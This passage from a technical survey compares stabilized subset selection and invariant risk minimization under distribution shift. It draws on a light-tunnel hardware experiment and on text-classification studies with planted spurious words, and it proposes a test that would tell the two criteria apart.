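Kühne and colleagues tested subset selection on a physical device in which they could cause the shifts themselves, a tunnel with a colored lamp and three pairs of sensors along its length. Each pair measures infrared and visible light. They drew the lamp's red, green and blue brightness at random and set Y to 1 if the first pair's infrared reading was above a threshold. The seven inputs are the three brightness settings and the four readings from the other two pairs.

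The misleading predictor is in the last pair. After the device produced Y, Kühne and colleagues used Y to set an extra infrared lamp above that pair and the angle of a polarizing filter that dims the light reaching it. In one training environment, the lamp stayed off and the filter did not turn. In the other two, Y = 1 made the lamp brighter and turned the filter, by different amounts. Each of the three environments supplied 10,000 observations. The last infrared sensor was therefore a very good predictor of Y in training.

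The test used 49 candidate environments. Some strengthen the training pattern and others reverse it, making the lamp brighter when Y = 0. For each predictor, an adversary picked the available environment that gave the lowest average prediction. The available set started as a single reference environment and grew to the 24 nearest, so the strongest reversals were never tested.

Stabilized classification, the version of stabilized regression for yes-or-no outcomes, checked all 128 subsets. Only one, made up of the three brightness settings and the middle pair of sensors, was both stable and predictive enough. Its predictor had the lowest error whenever the opponent could choose among five or more environments. The predictor using all seven inputs was the only one whose average prediction the opponent could lower, and it had the highest error when the opponent could choose among many environments.

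The selected subset also includes a stand-in. According to the device's published causal graph, which is incomplete, the stable blanket would contain only the brightness settings. But the sensors were related even when those settings were fixed, and Kühne and colleagues suspect that background light reaches all of them. The predictor that used only the brightness settings did worse in the reference environment than those that added the middle sensors. These sensors probably carry information about the background light, much as X does about C1, and they were not tampered with in any environment. The subset criterion could therefore keep the stand-in and drop the trap without being given the graph.

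The experiment is good evidence that the method works on real measurements when a shift breaks a correlation. It can't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose the disturbance and applied it to the input that ordinary training would rely on. There is less evidence from naturally occurring tables. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) adds a stability test to a method that learns small sets of rules and applies it to six of the datasets behind Nastl and Hardt's tasks. With ten rules, the method picked more of the expert-labeled causes than the version without the test on four of the six. The paper did not compare errors in new environments, though, and finding more causes did not lead to better predictions in Nastl and Hardt's study.

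### IRM on text

IRM's results on text depend on how researchers build the environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports that earlier work found little benefit from IRM when the environments were the genres of MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. IRM did better when researchers built the environments so that a known bias was more common in one than in another.

The paper takes the second route. It uses three collections of texts, in which the task is to recognize helpful book reviews, the topic of news articles, or whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance. It plants a misleading feature in each collection in three ways:

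- **Effect of the label:** a word inserted throughout the text agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **Hidden common cause:** a coin flip affects the label and also decides which word goes in, with an error rate of 1% or 10%.
- **Selection:** the training data keep mostly examples in which an existing feature happens to match the label.

In the test environment, the feature always indicates the wrong label. IRM and ordinary training both fit a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so they differ only in the objective.

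IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in the test environment in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. This is strong evidence that the IRMv1 penalty can remove a planted feature from a real language model's representation, where no single column corresponds to the inserted word. But a complete reversal is the most favorable test for IRM. IRM also helped in further experiments with actors' names and with the link between gender and profession, but λ needed careful tuning when the feature had some real meaning for the task.

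There may be an easier remedy when the user knows which feature is misleading. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study text from several sources in which the share of positive cases differs by source. For example, if one hospital collected mainly notes that mention drug abuse, a model can learn to recognize that hospital's style. If the hospital later collects ordinary notes, the model will overestimate drug abuse there. They tested nineteen algorithms, including IRM, on such shifts. Ordinary training was vulnerable, and removing the correlation between source and label from the training data, for instance by resampling, was a strong baseline. This method uses the same environment labels that IRM needs.

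### A test that would tell the two criteria apart

Nastl and Hardt ran IRM, subset methods and ordinary training on the same real data, and ordinary training performed best. But their study was not designed to show where the two criteria differ. Their subset methods are designed to find causes, not the most predictive stable subset. Their columns are ordinary measurements, with no obvious mixture for IRM to undo. Nobody controlled the shifts, so we cannot know whether two columns shifted together. Kühne and colleagues controlled the shifts but did not include IRM.

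A better test would give every method the same measurements twice, once as the original columns and once as invertible mixtures of them. A linear IRM should do equally well on both, while a subset method should lose its stable columns in most mixtures. The test would need several mixtures, because a single one can help a subset method by accident. In the cancelling example, the 45-degree mixture turns X1 − X2 into a column. A subset method then accepts that column and makes the same prediction as IRM, with the same risk if the shifts in X1 and X2 no longer cancel.

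The comparison would also need two kinds of shift after training. In one, two columns keep moving together as they did in training, which should favor a function that subtracts one from the other. In the other, they move separately, which should favor a subset of the original columns. There have to be more training environments than unstable directions, or IRM will fail because it has too few environments. The settings, especially λ, have to be chosen by a rule that doesn't use the test data.

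The light tunnel would suit this well. The lamp above the last pair of sensors already disturbs only that pair, and a second lamp shining on two pairs could shift their readings together.
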